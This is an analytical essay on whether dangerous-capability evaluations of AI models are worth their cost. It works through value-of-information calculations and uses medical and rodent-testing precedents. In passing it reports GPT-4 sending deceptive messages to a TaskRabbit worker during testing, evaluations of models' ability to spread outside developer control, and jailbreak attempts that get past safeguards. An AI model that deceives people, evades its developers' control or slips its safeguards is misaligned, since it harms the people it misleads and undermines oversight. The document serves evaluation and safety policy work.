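# Weighing the costs and benefits of dangerous-capability evaluations before any harm has appeared

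## What these evaluations are and why they are funded before any harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation ("evaluation" for short) tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. Evaluations usually cover help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, and autonomous AI research. Developers generally run them on their newest models before release and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer or a government has said in advance that it will respond. The response might be extra safeguards, restricted access, a delay or a withdrawal.

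In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued for treating these tests as a separate class. The 21 researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and research centres. Developers already tested models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but very few tests covered harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Training a general-purpose model also produces abilities that its developer didn't intend or foresee, so nobody can rule out a dangerous one from the design alone. Someone has to test the model, much as regulators rely on tests of drugs and airliners. The practice slightly predates the paper. ARC Evals, a nonprofit team, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude, before their wider release, for the ability to spread and sustain themselves outside their developers' control.

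### Three kinds of test

Most evaluations are sets of questions, tasks that the model carries out in a simulated environment, or experiments with human participants.

The Virology Capabilities Test is a question set, or exam, that the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity group SecureBio developed with 57 expert virologists. It has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The research group Epoch AI counts it among the three public biology benchmarks that AI companies use most, and notes that many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which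 one model outperformed 94% of the experts.

A computer can mark such an exam, so a developer can easily repeat it on every new model. But the exam measures only knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes the virology test as a measure of practical virology knowledge. The developer used only the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279 by its count.

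An agent task gives a model tools and a goal and lets it work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI planted no weak path for models to find, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The conditions favoured the attacker, though, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards,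 the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers give one group a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare how well they do. Hong and colleagues (2026), for instance, put 153 novices through laboratory tasks modelled on a viral genetics workflow. This design comes closest to measuring what matters for misuse, which is whether a would-be attacker gets further with the model than without it. It is also slow, and Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons development may inadvertently violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore tend to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps.

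None of these tests measures an actual attack, so someone has to infer the danger from the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of its members' practice, describes how developers do this. Experts write scenarios of how an attack might unfold and look for the bottleneck, the step that stops most people who try. If they think the bottleneck is laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the model can supply it. The inference depends heavily on the experts having picked the right step, because even an accurate test of the wrong one measures something irrelevant.

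### Capability and harm

Harm requires more than a capable model. Shevlane and colleagues argue that extreme harm also requires either misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm, or misalignment, where the model uses its abilities harmfully without anyone intending it. They proposed separate tests, called alignment evaluations, for misalignment. Even people who try to misuse a capable model may fail. Well-resourced terrorist groups often fail, and some experts think that the need for equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures would still stop most novices who had an AI model to advise them. A model with a dangerous capability may well never be misused while it is commercially available.

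A clean record doesn't show that a model is harmless either, and an unreleased model has no record. Users may not have found a dangerous ability yet. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason in steps made it markedly better. Harm is also hard to attribute. When recorded cyberattacks become more frequent, the cause may be AI assistance or better detection by defenders.

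A record without harm is even weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with some dangerous capability has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe each year, and a model without it has none. The first model would still have a 99% chance of getting through its first year without a catastrophe, so an observer learns almost nothing from one quiet year about which model is in use.

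Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. This is a sensible safety rule but too blunt for deciding what to spend, because it sets the probability of misuse at one. A funder has to estimate the actual probability, even if only roughly.

### The decision and its four outcomes

A funder pays for a test, the test produces a result, and the developer or the government may then respond. Everyone bears the outcome, including people who had no part in the earlier steps. Funding a test prevents harm only through the response, so if a developer would release the model in the same way whatever the result, the test prevents no harm.

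OpenAI describes one such response for GPT-6 Astra. It trained the model to refuse disallowed cyber requests more robustly and set a stricter boundary for accounts it judged higher risk. On the company's own set of jailbreak tests, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got through, so a response like this lowers the expected harm but does not remove it.

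If the developer acts on what the test reports, the chain can end in four ways.

| | The test reports the capability | The test reports no capability |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has it** | True positive: the developer pays for a response, which prevents part of the expected harm | False negative: the developer releases the model with no response, and the full expected harm remains |
| **The model lacks it** | False positive: the developer pays for a response that prevents nothing | True negative: the developer releases the model, and the test is the only cost |

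A false negative is a missed danger, and a false positive is a false alarm. The false negative rate, β, is the probability that the test misses a capability that is present, and 1 − β is the test's sensitivity. The false positive rate, α, is the probability that the test reports a capability that is absent. Each rate refers to only one row of the table, so when very few models have the capability, a test with a low α can still produce more false alarms than correct detections.

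The rows concern capability rather than harm. A test that correctly reports a capability is therefore a true positive even if nobody ever misuses that capability, though the response may look like wasted money afterwards. Critics who count every uneventful release as a false alarm are confusing capability with harm.

Real results are often less clear-cut than this. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, although its testing had found no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The company could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent and called it a "precautionary approach". Such cases belong in the left-hand column because the developer responded, but the developer did not know which row applied when it had to decide.

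### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess, so policymakers are likely to face decisions before the evidence is in. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), which more than 100 independent experts helped to produce, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

Rules made early, on limited evidence, may be ineffective or harmful, and governments may then entrench them. For example, some existing rules require closer risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it runs, which may make these thresholds less effective. In cybersecurity, an overly broad restriction could weaken defence because defenders use many of the same methods as attackers to find software vulnerabilities.

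Waiting for harm also has risks. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month, so a government that starts drafting after the first disaster will spend a long time without a law. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall them. Reassuring evidence can also go out of date within months. In February 2026 the report stated that AI systems did not reliably carry out long, multi-stage cyberattacks. In April, AISI reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two models had broken into the hardened network.

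The report makes no policy recommendations and takes no position on which mistake is worse. That depends on how large the harm is and how hard a bad rule would be to repeal, and both vary by risk.

Testing is a middle course between doing nothing and intervening right away. A funder commits a limited sum now, and the larger expense of a response follows only if the results justify it. Many developers have made "if-then" commitments of this kind, under which they apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. Testing can also produce evidence before a model is released, without waiting for an incident among the public.

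Funding these evaluations before any harm still needs justifying, partly for the same reasons as any other early measure. Somebody has to choose the thresholds in advance, on thin evidence, and a badly chosen threshold can become as entrenched as a badly chosen law. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world risk. Shevlane and colleagues add that people may trust the results too much, and a company might then release a risky model under a false sense of security. In that case, funding the evaluation would have made things worse.

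They also describe hazards in the testing itself. Someone could use a test's dangerous questions and answers to train a model in the skill being tested. Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, produces techniques that a bad actor could copy. A rival company may learn from published results that it has fallen behind and be tempted to cut its own safety work. The early test of GPT-4 involved sending deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Anyone weighing whether a test is worthwhile has to count these risks as well as the spending on wages and computing.

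### Who pays

Developers do most of the testing and pay for it. In a report on outside assessors, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes risk assessment as the work of developers' internal teams, which third parties can complement and support. One good reason for this is that a company's own staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. The weakness is that much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, while a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure because firms have too little incentive to spend as much on reducing the risk as society would want.

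Governments and donors provide some of the missing funding. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the Zero Energy test is publicly funded. Philanthropic funders support nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, and AI companies now test their own models with the virology exam that those two groups built.

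## When a test is worth its price

An evaluation is worth only as much as the decisions it improves. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, built a general method on this point. They defined the value of a piece of information as the gain from changing one's choice after learning it, which is zero if the choice stays the same. Since nobody knows a test's result in advance, they averaged this gain over every possible result, weighted by probability, and then subtracted the cost of the experiment. A test is worth its price if the remainder is positive.

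The subtraction only makes sense if costs and benefits share a unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug, who might use the number of patients cured to measure both the drug's benefit and the cost of further trials. When a consequence has no obvious price, they suggest asking what the decision maker would pay to avoid it. AI evaluations can use dollars. The test cost, K, then includes a sum for hazards such as leaked test questions. Adding up dollars assumes that every dollar matters equally, which is doubtful for a catastrophe. A funder who thinks one loss of $10 billion is worse than a thousand losses of $10 million can enter a larger figure for the $10 billion loss.

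### Release, respond or test

A developer with a new model can release it as it is, respond without testing, or test it and respond only if the test indicates the dangerous capability. Each option has an expected cost, which is the average of its costs across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This includes costs to everyone, not just the company.

Releasing the model causes no harm if the model lacks the capability, and an expected harm of L if it has the capability. Before any test, the developer assigns probability p to the model having the capability, so the expected harm from release is pL.

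Responding without a test costs C whether or not the model has the capability. If the model has it, which has probability p, the response prevents a share e of the loss L, and (1 − e)L remains. The expected cost is C + p(1 − e)L.

Testing costs K, and then leads to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Cost on top of K |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | p(1 − β) | C + (1 − e)L |
| False negative | pβ | L |
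| False positive | (1 − p)α | C |
| True negative | (1 − p)(1 − α) | 0 |

The net benefit of responding to a model that really has the capability is A = eL − C. If A is negative, the response costs more than the harm it prevents even when the danger is certain, so a test that could only lead to that response is pointless.

Suppose that without a test the developer would release the model. A negative result changes nothing. A true positive brings a gain of A, and a false positive wastes C. After paying for the test, the net value is:

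p(1 − β)A − (1 − p)αC − K

Now suppose that without a test the developer would respond. Here a positive result changes nothing. A true negative saves C, and a false negative loses A, because the developer drops a response that it needed. The net value is:

(1 − p)(1 − α)C − pβA − K

Which formula applies depends on whether releasing or responding is cheaper. Releasing has an expected cost of pL and responding has an expected cost of C + p(1 − e)L, so they are equal at p = C/(eL), the break-even prior. A test is worth running only if it lowers the expected cost compared with the cheaper option, which is releasing when p is below the break-even prior and responding when p is above it.

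### An illustrative example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that releasing a model with the capability would cause an expected loss of $10 billion, and that the response prevents 80% of that loss and costs $50 million. The test costs $2 million, misses the capability in 20% of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm in 10% of those that don't. A is then $7.95 billion, and the break-even prior is 0.625%, or one model in 160.

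At that prior, releasing and responding each have an expected cost of $62.5 million. Testing first lowers the expected cost to $29.7 million, a net gain of about $32.8 million. True positives save $39.75 million, false alarms cost about $5 million, and the test itself costs $2 million.

The table gives the expected cost of each course, in millions of dollars, at several priors.

| Prior probability | Release untested | Respond untested | Test first | Cheapest |
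|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5.0 | 51.0 | 8.8 | Release |
| 0.3% | 30.0 | 56.0 | 17.9 | Test |
| 0.625% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 29.7 | Test |
| 1% | 100.0 | 70.0 | 43.4 | Test |
| 2% | 200.0 | 90.0 | 79.7 | Test |
| 5% | 500.0 | 150.0 | 188.8 | Respond |

A test that never erred would be worth more, but not without limit. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this limit the expected value of perfect information, and they use it as a ceiling on what anyone should spend on finding out. In the example, at the break-even prior, it is $49.7 million. The imperfect test captures 70% of that before its own cost, which is exactly 1 − β − α. (The match holds only at the break-even prior.)

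No test for a $10 billion danger could be worth even $50 million, because the developer can always respond without testing, at a cost of $50 million. The most a test can save is the cost of a response that it shows to be unnecessary.

This ceiling disappears if responding without evidence isn't an option. The company's managers may refuse to delay a profitable release on a suspicion, or the law may bar a regulator from restricting a model without a positive test. The test then only has to be better than releasing the model untested, however high the prior. At a prior of 10%, the illustrative test would be worth about $630 million compared with an untested release, but would lose about $120 million compared with responding straight away. So to value a test, people have to know what the developer would do without it.

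### The range of priors in which testing pays

Setting the two net values to zero and solving for p gives the ends of the range in which testing is the cheapest course.

Lower end: (αC + K) / ((1 − β)A + αC)

Upper end: ((1 − α)C − K) / ((1 − α)C + βA)

With the illustrative numbers, testing pays for priors from about 0.11% to 2.6%.

Medicine has used the same structure for decades. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two such probabilities for a physician who suspects a disease. The physician should test only when the probability of disease falls between them. Below the lower one, the "testing threshold", the physician should withhold treatment, and above the higher one, the "test-treatment threshold", the physician should treat without further testing. They calculated both thresholds from the reliability and risks of the test and the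 benefits and risks of the treatment. For AI, the dangerous capability takes the place of the disease and the response takes the place of the treatment. The comparison is weakest for the prior probability, because a physician can often look up how common a disease is among similar patients, while a developer has no such record for a capability that no earlier model had.

Estimating p and L is a separate problem, but a funder can't avoid it by declining to name a number. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that once a large sample is in, people who started with different priors may well agree on what to do. But the decision whether to take a sample at all depends critically on the prior, at least when there will be only one sample or when each further sample is expensive. They call choosing a prior "a vital and unavoidable responsibility of the decision maker". A rough estimate can be enough, because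 the test pays over a wide range of priors. The upper end of that range in the example is about 24 times the lower end, and a funder who can only place the prior between 0.2% and 2% already knows that the test pays.

In the example, the range disappears when the test costs more than about $34.8 million, because the result is then worth less than the test's price even at the break-even prior.

### Below the range and above it

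At a prior of 0.05%, which lies below the range, a positive result would raise the probability of the capability to only about 0.4%, because nearly all positives at such a low prior are false alarms. That is still under the break-even prior of 0.625%, so releasing the model would remain cheaper even after a positive result. In practice, a company would find that release very hard to defend and would probably respond to the result instead. Testing and then following the result would raise its expected cost from $5 million to $8.8 million. It would be cheaper to release the model untested and save the money for a risk with a higher prior.

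At 5%, which is above the range, the developer should respond at once, because waiting for the test result would gain it nothing. The test misses one dangerous model in five, so even a negative result lowers the probability only to about 1.2%, which is still above break-even. Treating a negative result as an all-clear would raise the expected cost from $150 million to $188.8 million. That increase is a rough estimate of the cost of the false sense of security that Shevlane and colleagues warned about. A more sensitive test might later justify lifting the safeguards.

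The test's benefit changes across the range. At a prior of 0.3%, the developer would release the model if it didn't test, and testing reduces the expected harm from $30 million to $10.8 million. At 2%, the developer would respond if it didn't test, and testing increases the expected harm from $40 million to $72 million because some dangerous models now slip through. The test is still worth its price, since it saves about $44 million in safeguards that would mostly have been unnecessary. But near the top of the range, the benefit is cheaper and faster release, which goes largely to the developer and its customers, so a donor who cares only about preventing harm has no reason to pay for the test there.

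### Tests that cannot change a decision

Even a free test is worth running only if its result might change the decision. According to a basic theorem in *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides on Bayesian decision theory, it is strictly better to wait for the result of such a test before deciding. If the illustrative test were free, the range in which it is worth running would widen only slightly, to between 0.08% and 2.75%. Outside that range, neither result should change what the developer does, so the test has no value for the release decision and the $2 million spent on it would be lost.

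The prior is only one reason a result might change nothing. A company may have announced a release date it won't move, or may already have decided to apply its strictest safeguards to every new model. In either case, the evaluation has zero value by this calculation, however accurate it is.

Many researchers would object that people still learn something from such a test. A result that comes too late for one model may help with the next, show how quickly an ability is growing, or reveal that the test is too easy. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range gave AISI a baseline for judging the later models.

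The objection is right, and the calculation can account for it by including the later decision. Suppose, again for illustration, that a result can't affect today's release but has a 10% chance of changing a decision about the next model, and that the change would save $30 million. The result is then worth $3 million, which justifies a $2 million test. If the chance were 5%, the result would be worth $1.5 million, less than the test costs. If a fresh test of the next model would settle that decision anyway, today's result is worth only what it adds to the fresh test, which may be little. The claim that a test "will inform future work" is therefore a reason to fund it only if somebody can name the future decision and the result that would change it.

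Sometimes the person who makes that decision works outside the organisation that ran the test. Raiffa and Schlaifer note that when scientists run an experiment with no immediate choice in mind, an obvious way to report it is to give the data. A government and a rival developer may start from different priors and face different consequences, so each needs the detailed results, not just a verdict that the model passed. A published test can therefore be worth more to society than to the organisation that ran it, though publication has the hazards that Shevlane and colleagues describe.

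Information can also do harm when people misread it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who take advice from an AI system. Free advice can never hurt someone who uses it perfectly, because they can ignore it. But people often treat the advice as independent of what they already know when both rest on the same evidence. In the model, this double counting can make their decisions worse than if they had received no advice.

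Evaluators can easily make the same mistake. For example, a developer with a prior of 5% might run two biology exams, each with the illustrative error rates, and treat them as independent when they overlap so heavily that they always agree. After two negative results, the developer thinks the probability has fallen to about 0.26% and releases the model. The correct figure is still 1.2%, because the second exam added no information, and the developer should have responded. The mistake raises the expected cost by about $42 million, far more than the price of either exam.

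### What moves the range

Changing one illustrative number at a time shows which of them matter and how.

| Change to the example | Lower end | Break-even prior | Upper end | Largest net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 0.625% | 2.6% | $32.8m |
| Loss of $100bn instead of $10bn | 0.011% | 0.0625% | 0.27% | $33.0m |
| Response prevents 40% instead of 80% | 0.22% | 1.25% | 5.1% | $32.6m |
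| Response costs $500m instead of $50m | 0.86% | 6.25% | 23% | $326.1m |
| Test costs $10m instead of $2m | 0.24% | 0.625% | 2.1% | $24.8m |

If the loss is ten times larger, the test's maximum value hardly changes, but the range of priors at which testing is worthwhile shifts down tenfold. A larger loss can therefore make a test worthwhile that otherwise wouldn't be, but it doesn't always justify a bigger testing budget. At a prior of 1%, for example, it puts the developer above the range, where the right course is to respond straight away without testing.

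If the safeguards instead cost $500 million, a test that can show they are unnecessary is worth up to ten times as much. One would therefore expect testing to be most thorough when the response is a long delay or a withdrawal, and lighter when it is a cheap filter that the developer might as well switch on for every model.

The row for a weaker response has a medical counterpart. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis*, extended Pauker and Kassirer's approach to treatments that sometimes fail. Safeguards on AI models can fail too, as the jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra showed. If the response prevents only half as much harm, the developer needs to be about twice as sure of the danger before using it, and the range of probabilities that justifies testing also moves up.

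The table treats the error rates as fixed, which probably makes testing look less useful than it is. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that many medical tests produce a score, and the doctor can choose where to draw the line between positive and negative. The best line depends on the probability of disease before the test. Analysts who ignore this recommend too little testing.

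Most AI evaluations also produce a score, such as the percentage of correct answers or of completed attacks. Suppose that a developer with a high prior lowers the score at which it counts a result as positive. The false negative rate might fall from 20% to 5% and the false positive rate rise from 10% to 40%. Testing would then be worthwhile up to a prior of 6.5% instead of 2.6%. A developer with a low prior could instead count only very high scores as positive. With a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 50%, the lowest prior at which testing is worthwhile would fall from 0.11% to 0.06%. These error rates are invented too, but in general a test is useful over a wider range of priors if the developer can adjust the cutoff. However, developers usually set their capability thresholds in advance, partly so that nobody can change the cutoff after seeing the score. A developer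 would therefore have to choose the cutoff for each model before running the test.

### Why a developer would spend less

So far the loss has included harm to everyone. A company deciding for itself would count only the part it bears, through lawsuits, lost business or harm to its own staff and property. Suppose this part is 1% of the loss, or $100 million in the example, while the company pays the whole cost of the test and the response.

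A, the benefit of responding to a dangerous model, shrinks from $7.95 billion to $30 million. The company would now test only if its prior were above about 24%, more than 200 times the threshold for society. It would respond without a test only if its prior were above about 84%. If the company tests the model at a prior of 0.625% and acts on the result, society gains $32.8 million but the company loses $6.8 million.

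Subsidizing the test would close little of this gap. If a government covered the entire $2 million, the company's threshold would fall only from 24% to 17%, because a positive result would still commit it to a $50 million response that mostly protects other people. The company could accept the free test and ignore the result, but then the public would have paid for nothing. Competition widens the gap, because customers lost to a rival are a cost to the company but not necessarily to society. If the expected loss of customers raised the company's response cost from $50 million to $100 million, it would not respond even if it were certain of the danger.

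Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with an economic model. In their model, neither mandatory testing nor mandatory regulatory approval is enough by itself to produce the best outcome for society. When testing is cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability for the harm comes very close, even if developers can pay only part of the damages. In the illustrative example, at a prior of 0.625%, a developer would choose to test only if it had to bear at least about 18% of the loss, or $1.8 billion. Only some developers could pay that much.

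Liability works less well when companies and regulators disagree about the danger. Damages won't deter a developer that believes p is close to zero, because it never expects to owe them. The newer version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers taxes meant to make developers pay for the expected harm. These fail partly because beliefs differ and partly because the regulator can't observe what a developer believes. The paper proposes that the regulator decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial under controlled conditions, and then use the trial's results to decide between public release and withdrawal. In the model this achieves the best outcome for society, but the regulator needs a reasonable estimate of the danger and the authority to act on it.

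Real developers test much more than a company that expected to bear only 1% of the loss would. They may expect to bear more than that, since a disaster could ruin their reputation or bring in strict laws. Many of their staff also care about the harm itself. The calculation still suggests that companies will be most reluctant to test where a positive result would be expensive to act on.

### Rodent cancer tests in the 1980s

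Economists and health researchers applied this kind of reasoning to another costly safety test long before anyone evaluated AI models. US regulators relied on the lifetime rodent test to find out whether a chemical might cause cancer in people. Laboratories gave rats and mice high doses for about two years, then killed them and looked for tumours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubts Raised on Testing for Carcinogens*, a test could cost $1 million per chemical. American companies made or processed at least 50,000 chemicals, and officials estimated that fewer than 10% had been adequately tested. At $1 million each, testing all 50,000 would have cost $50 billion.

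In 1988 the economist Lester Lave, the physician Gilbert Omenn and their co-authors asked in *Nature* whether the test was worth its cost. They could not measure its error rates directly, because nobody knew whether most chemicals caused cancer in humans. So they compared results in rats with results in mice, which agreed for 70% of the chemicals in the government's testing programme. Because rats and mice resemble each other more than either resembles people, Lave and his colleagues reasoned that the tests would predict human cancer correctly at most 70% of the time.

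They then put a price on both kinds of mistake: the extra cancer cases when a dangerous chemical tested as safe, and the loss of useful products when a safe one tested as dangerous. For most chemicals, the rodent test wasn't worth its cost. They thought society would do better with several cheap laboratory tests on cells. Omenn and Lave (1986) had already argued in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity* that such tests were accurate enough to screen the many chemicals that nobody had tested properly.

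A test that is only 70% accurate can still be worth its price. If the illustrative AI test's false-positive and false-negative rates were both 30%, it would still be worth its price for priors between about 0.3% and 1.4%, with a gain of up to $17.9 million. The rodent test did badly because it was also expensive and slow, and because the stakes for a typical chemical were modest. Lave and Omenn showed in *Screening Toxic Chemicals* (1988) that the best screening test isn't necessarily the most accurate or the cheapest.

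The same is true of the AI example. At the break-even prior, the $2 million test has a net gain of $32.8 million. A $200,000 test with both error rates at 35% would gain only $14.7 million. A $20 million test that missed 15% of the dangerous models instead of 20% would also gain less than the $2 million test, only $17.3 million, because the extra accuracy would cost more than it saved.

Defenders of the rodent test had a good reply. Jack Moore, then acting deputy administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency, told the Los Angeles Times that it was probably the most reliable indicator short of human data. Raymond Tennant, a government researcher, had studied four of the cheap cell tests, and none detected the three most potent carcinogens in his sample. Cell tests work well for chemicals that damage genes directly and poorly for those that cause cancer in other ways. An average false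 negative rate can therefore mislead, because if a test tends to miss the worst cases, its misses cause larger losses than average. A calculation that uses the same L for every dangerous chemical or model will then overrate the test.

The price of the test mattered more for chemicals than it does in the AI example, because there were tens of thousands of chemicals to test. In the AI example, doubling the illustrative test cost to $4 million raises the lower end of the range only from 0.11% to 0.14%. False alarms affect that lower end more than the price of the test does.

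The time a test takes can also matter. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), some of them Environmental Protection Agency staff, included the duration of toxicity tests and the cost of delay in one calculation in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*. During a two-year rodent study, people may go on breathing or eating a chemical that turns out to cause cancer.

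## What evaluations cost

In the illustrative example, the test cost, K, was $2 million. K includes everything that anyone spends or risks to run the evaluation, and most of it is not spending on computing. The table shows an illustrative breakdown of the $2 million.

| Part of K | Illustrative cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test | $800,000 | A $2.4 million test serves for three models |
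| Staff time to run it and study the results | $300,000 | About a year and a half of one person's work |
| Comparison with human experts | $150,000 | Experts attempt the same tasks for pay |
| Computing | $50,000 | Several repeats of each task |
| Secure facilities and monitoring | $200,000 | One model's share of a shared system |
| Accidents during testing | $500,000 | An average, since most tests cause no damage |
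| Delay to release | $0 | The test ends before the planned launch |

Actual prices are easiest to find for building tests and for computing. Figures for the other costs are rougher, and before the summer of 2026 few testers had reason to estimate the cost of accidents.

### Building a test

In February 2026 Luca Righetti, writing for the nonprofit METR, compared the costs of three biology tests. The uplift trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, cost $2.9 million. The trial cost a third less than LAB-Bench, even though it was an eight-week laboratory experiment and LAB-Bench is a written exam.

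Righetti helped run the trial and wants more like it, so he isn't a neutral judge. A developer can reuse an exam on every new model, while a trial measures only the models its participants used. Righetti replies that models now beat most biology exams within months, and that an exam loses much of its value once it can no longer show that models fall short of experts. LAB-Bench's building cost would come to about $97,000 per model if it were useful for 30 models, and about $970,000 if it were useful for only three. Most of a trial's cost is also fixed, and organisers can easily add another model once they have recruited participants.

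This affects how a funder uses K. Before anyone builds a test, the funder should compare its full cost with its total value across all the models it will be used on. Once the test exists, the money spent building it can't be recovered, so only the remaining costs matter in deciding whether to run it again. It can therefore make sense to run an existing test on a model that would never have justified building it.

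Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially those good at running operations, and that money matters less. The biology trial took four people more than a year. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit the participants before the eight weeks could begin.

When skilled staff are scarce, a test costs more than their salaries, because a team that builds one test can't build another at the same time. Suppose four people earn a combined $1 million a year and could have spent the year on a different test worth $3 million more than its cost. The true cost of their year is then $4 million. A donor who offers another $1 million may get nothing for it until somebody trains or hires a second team.

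Government testers compete with private companies for technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with drawing top technical staff into government even though it pays less than private companies. By November 2024, a year after its founding, AISI had already put thousands of staff hours into its sets of tests.

Cyber tests take a lot of this labour. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes how the institute moved from public hacking puzzles to its own networks. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and they seldom included defenders watching for intruders. A realistic network needs several operating systems, a believable layout and working defensive tools. Constantin reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built the Zero Energy network over five months. If ten people had worked on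 it full-time at $250,000 a year each (both figures are illustrative), the labour would have cost about $1 million.

Even copying a known attack for a test can be slow. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States told SIGNAL Media that a complex attack may have 100 steps, and that someone has to reconstruct every one. Reproducing one common ransomware technique used to take a team of experts weeks or months, and some companies charge tens of thousands of dollars for such work.

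### Running a test

Running Zero Energy was much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Constantin. The fastest run cost about $50. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000 in total, or one five-hundredth of the illustrative labour bill for the network.

Larger sets of agent tasks cost more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, collects prices for many of them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents on shared tasks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine sets of tasks. That averages less than $2 a run, but the cost varies enormously. The table shows the cost of running one agent through a whole set once.

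| Set of tasks | What the agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customer service requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Solves general problems using tools, text and images | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each | About $5,500 |
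| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 AI research papers | About $9,500 |

These are general tests, though the last two are relevant to the danger of autonomous AI research. Those two cost the most because the agent has to run experiments on specialised chips, and for PaperBench another model has to grade the work against more than 8,000 criteria.

Running an evaluation once is seldom enough, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On one customer service test, an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single attempt, but its score fell to 25% when a task counted only if the agent solved it on all eight attempts. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from about $40,000 to roughly $320,000.

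For misuse, consistency matters less than whether the model can succeed at all, since an attacker can keep trying. Testers still need repeated attempts to find that out. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete its earlier network, The Last Ones, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, ten full-length attempts would cost $5,000.

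An expensive test isn't necessarily thorough. In an example from Hugging Face, one agent cost $1,577 to run on a set of web-browsing tasks and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. The agents used different models and scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and plan its steps. Another project found that costs varied 33-fold on identical tasks, with much of the variation due to the scaffold. But giving the same agent a larger token budget often reveals more ability, so testers can't simply choose the cheapest setting.

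Hugging Face argues that academics and government institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. That is easy to believe for a university group, since one GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's yearly travel budget. It is less convincing for an institute like AISI, given what Zero Energy cost to run. The five months spent building it were probably a greater constraint than money.

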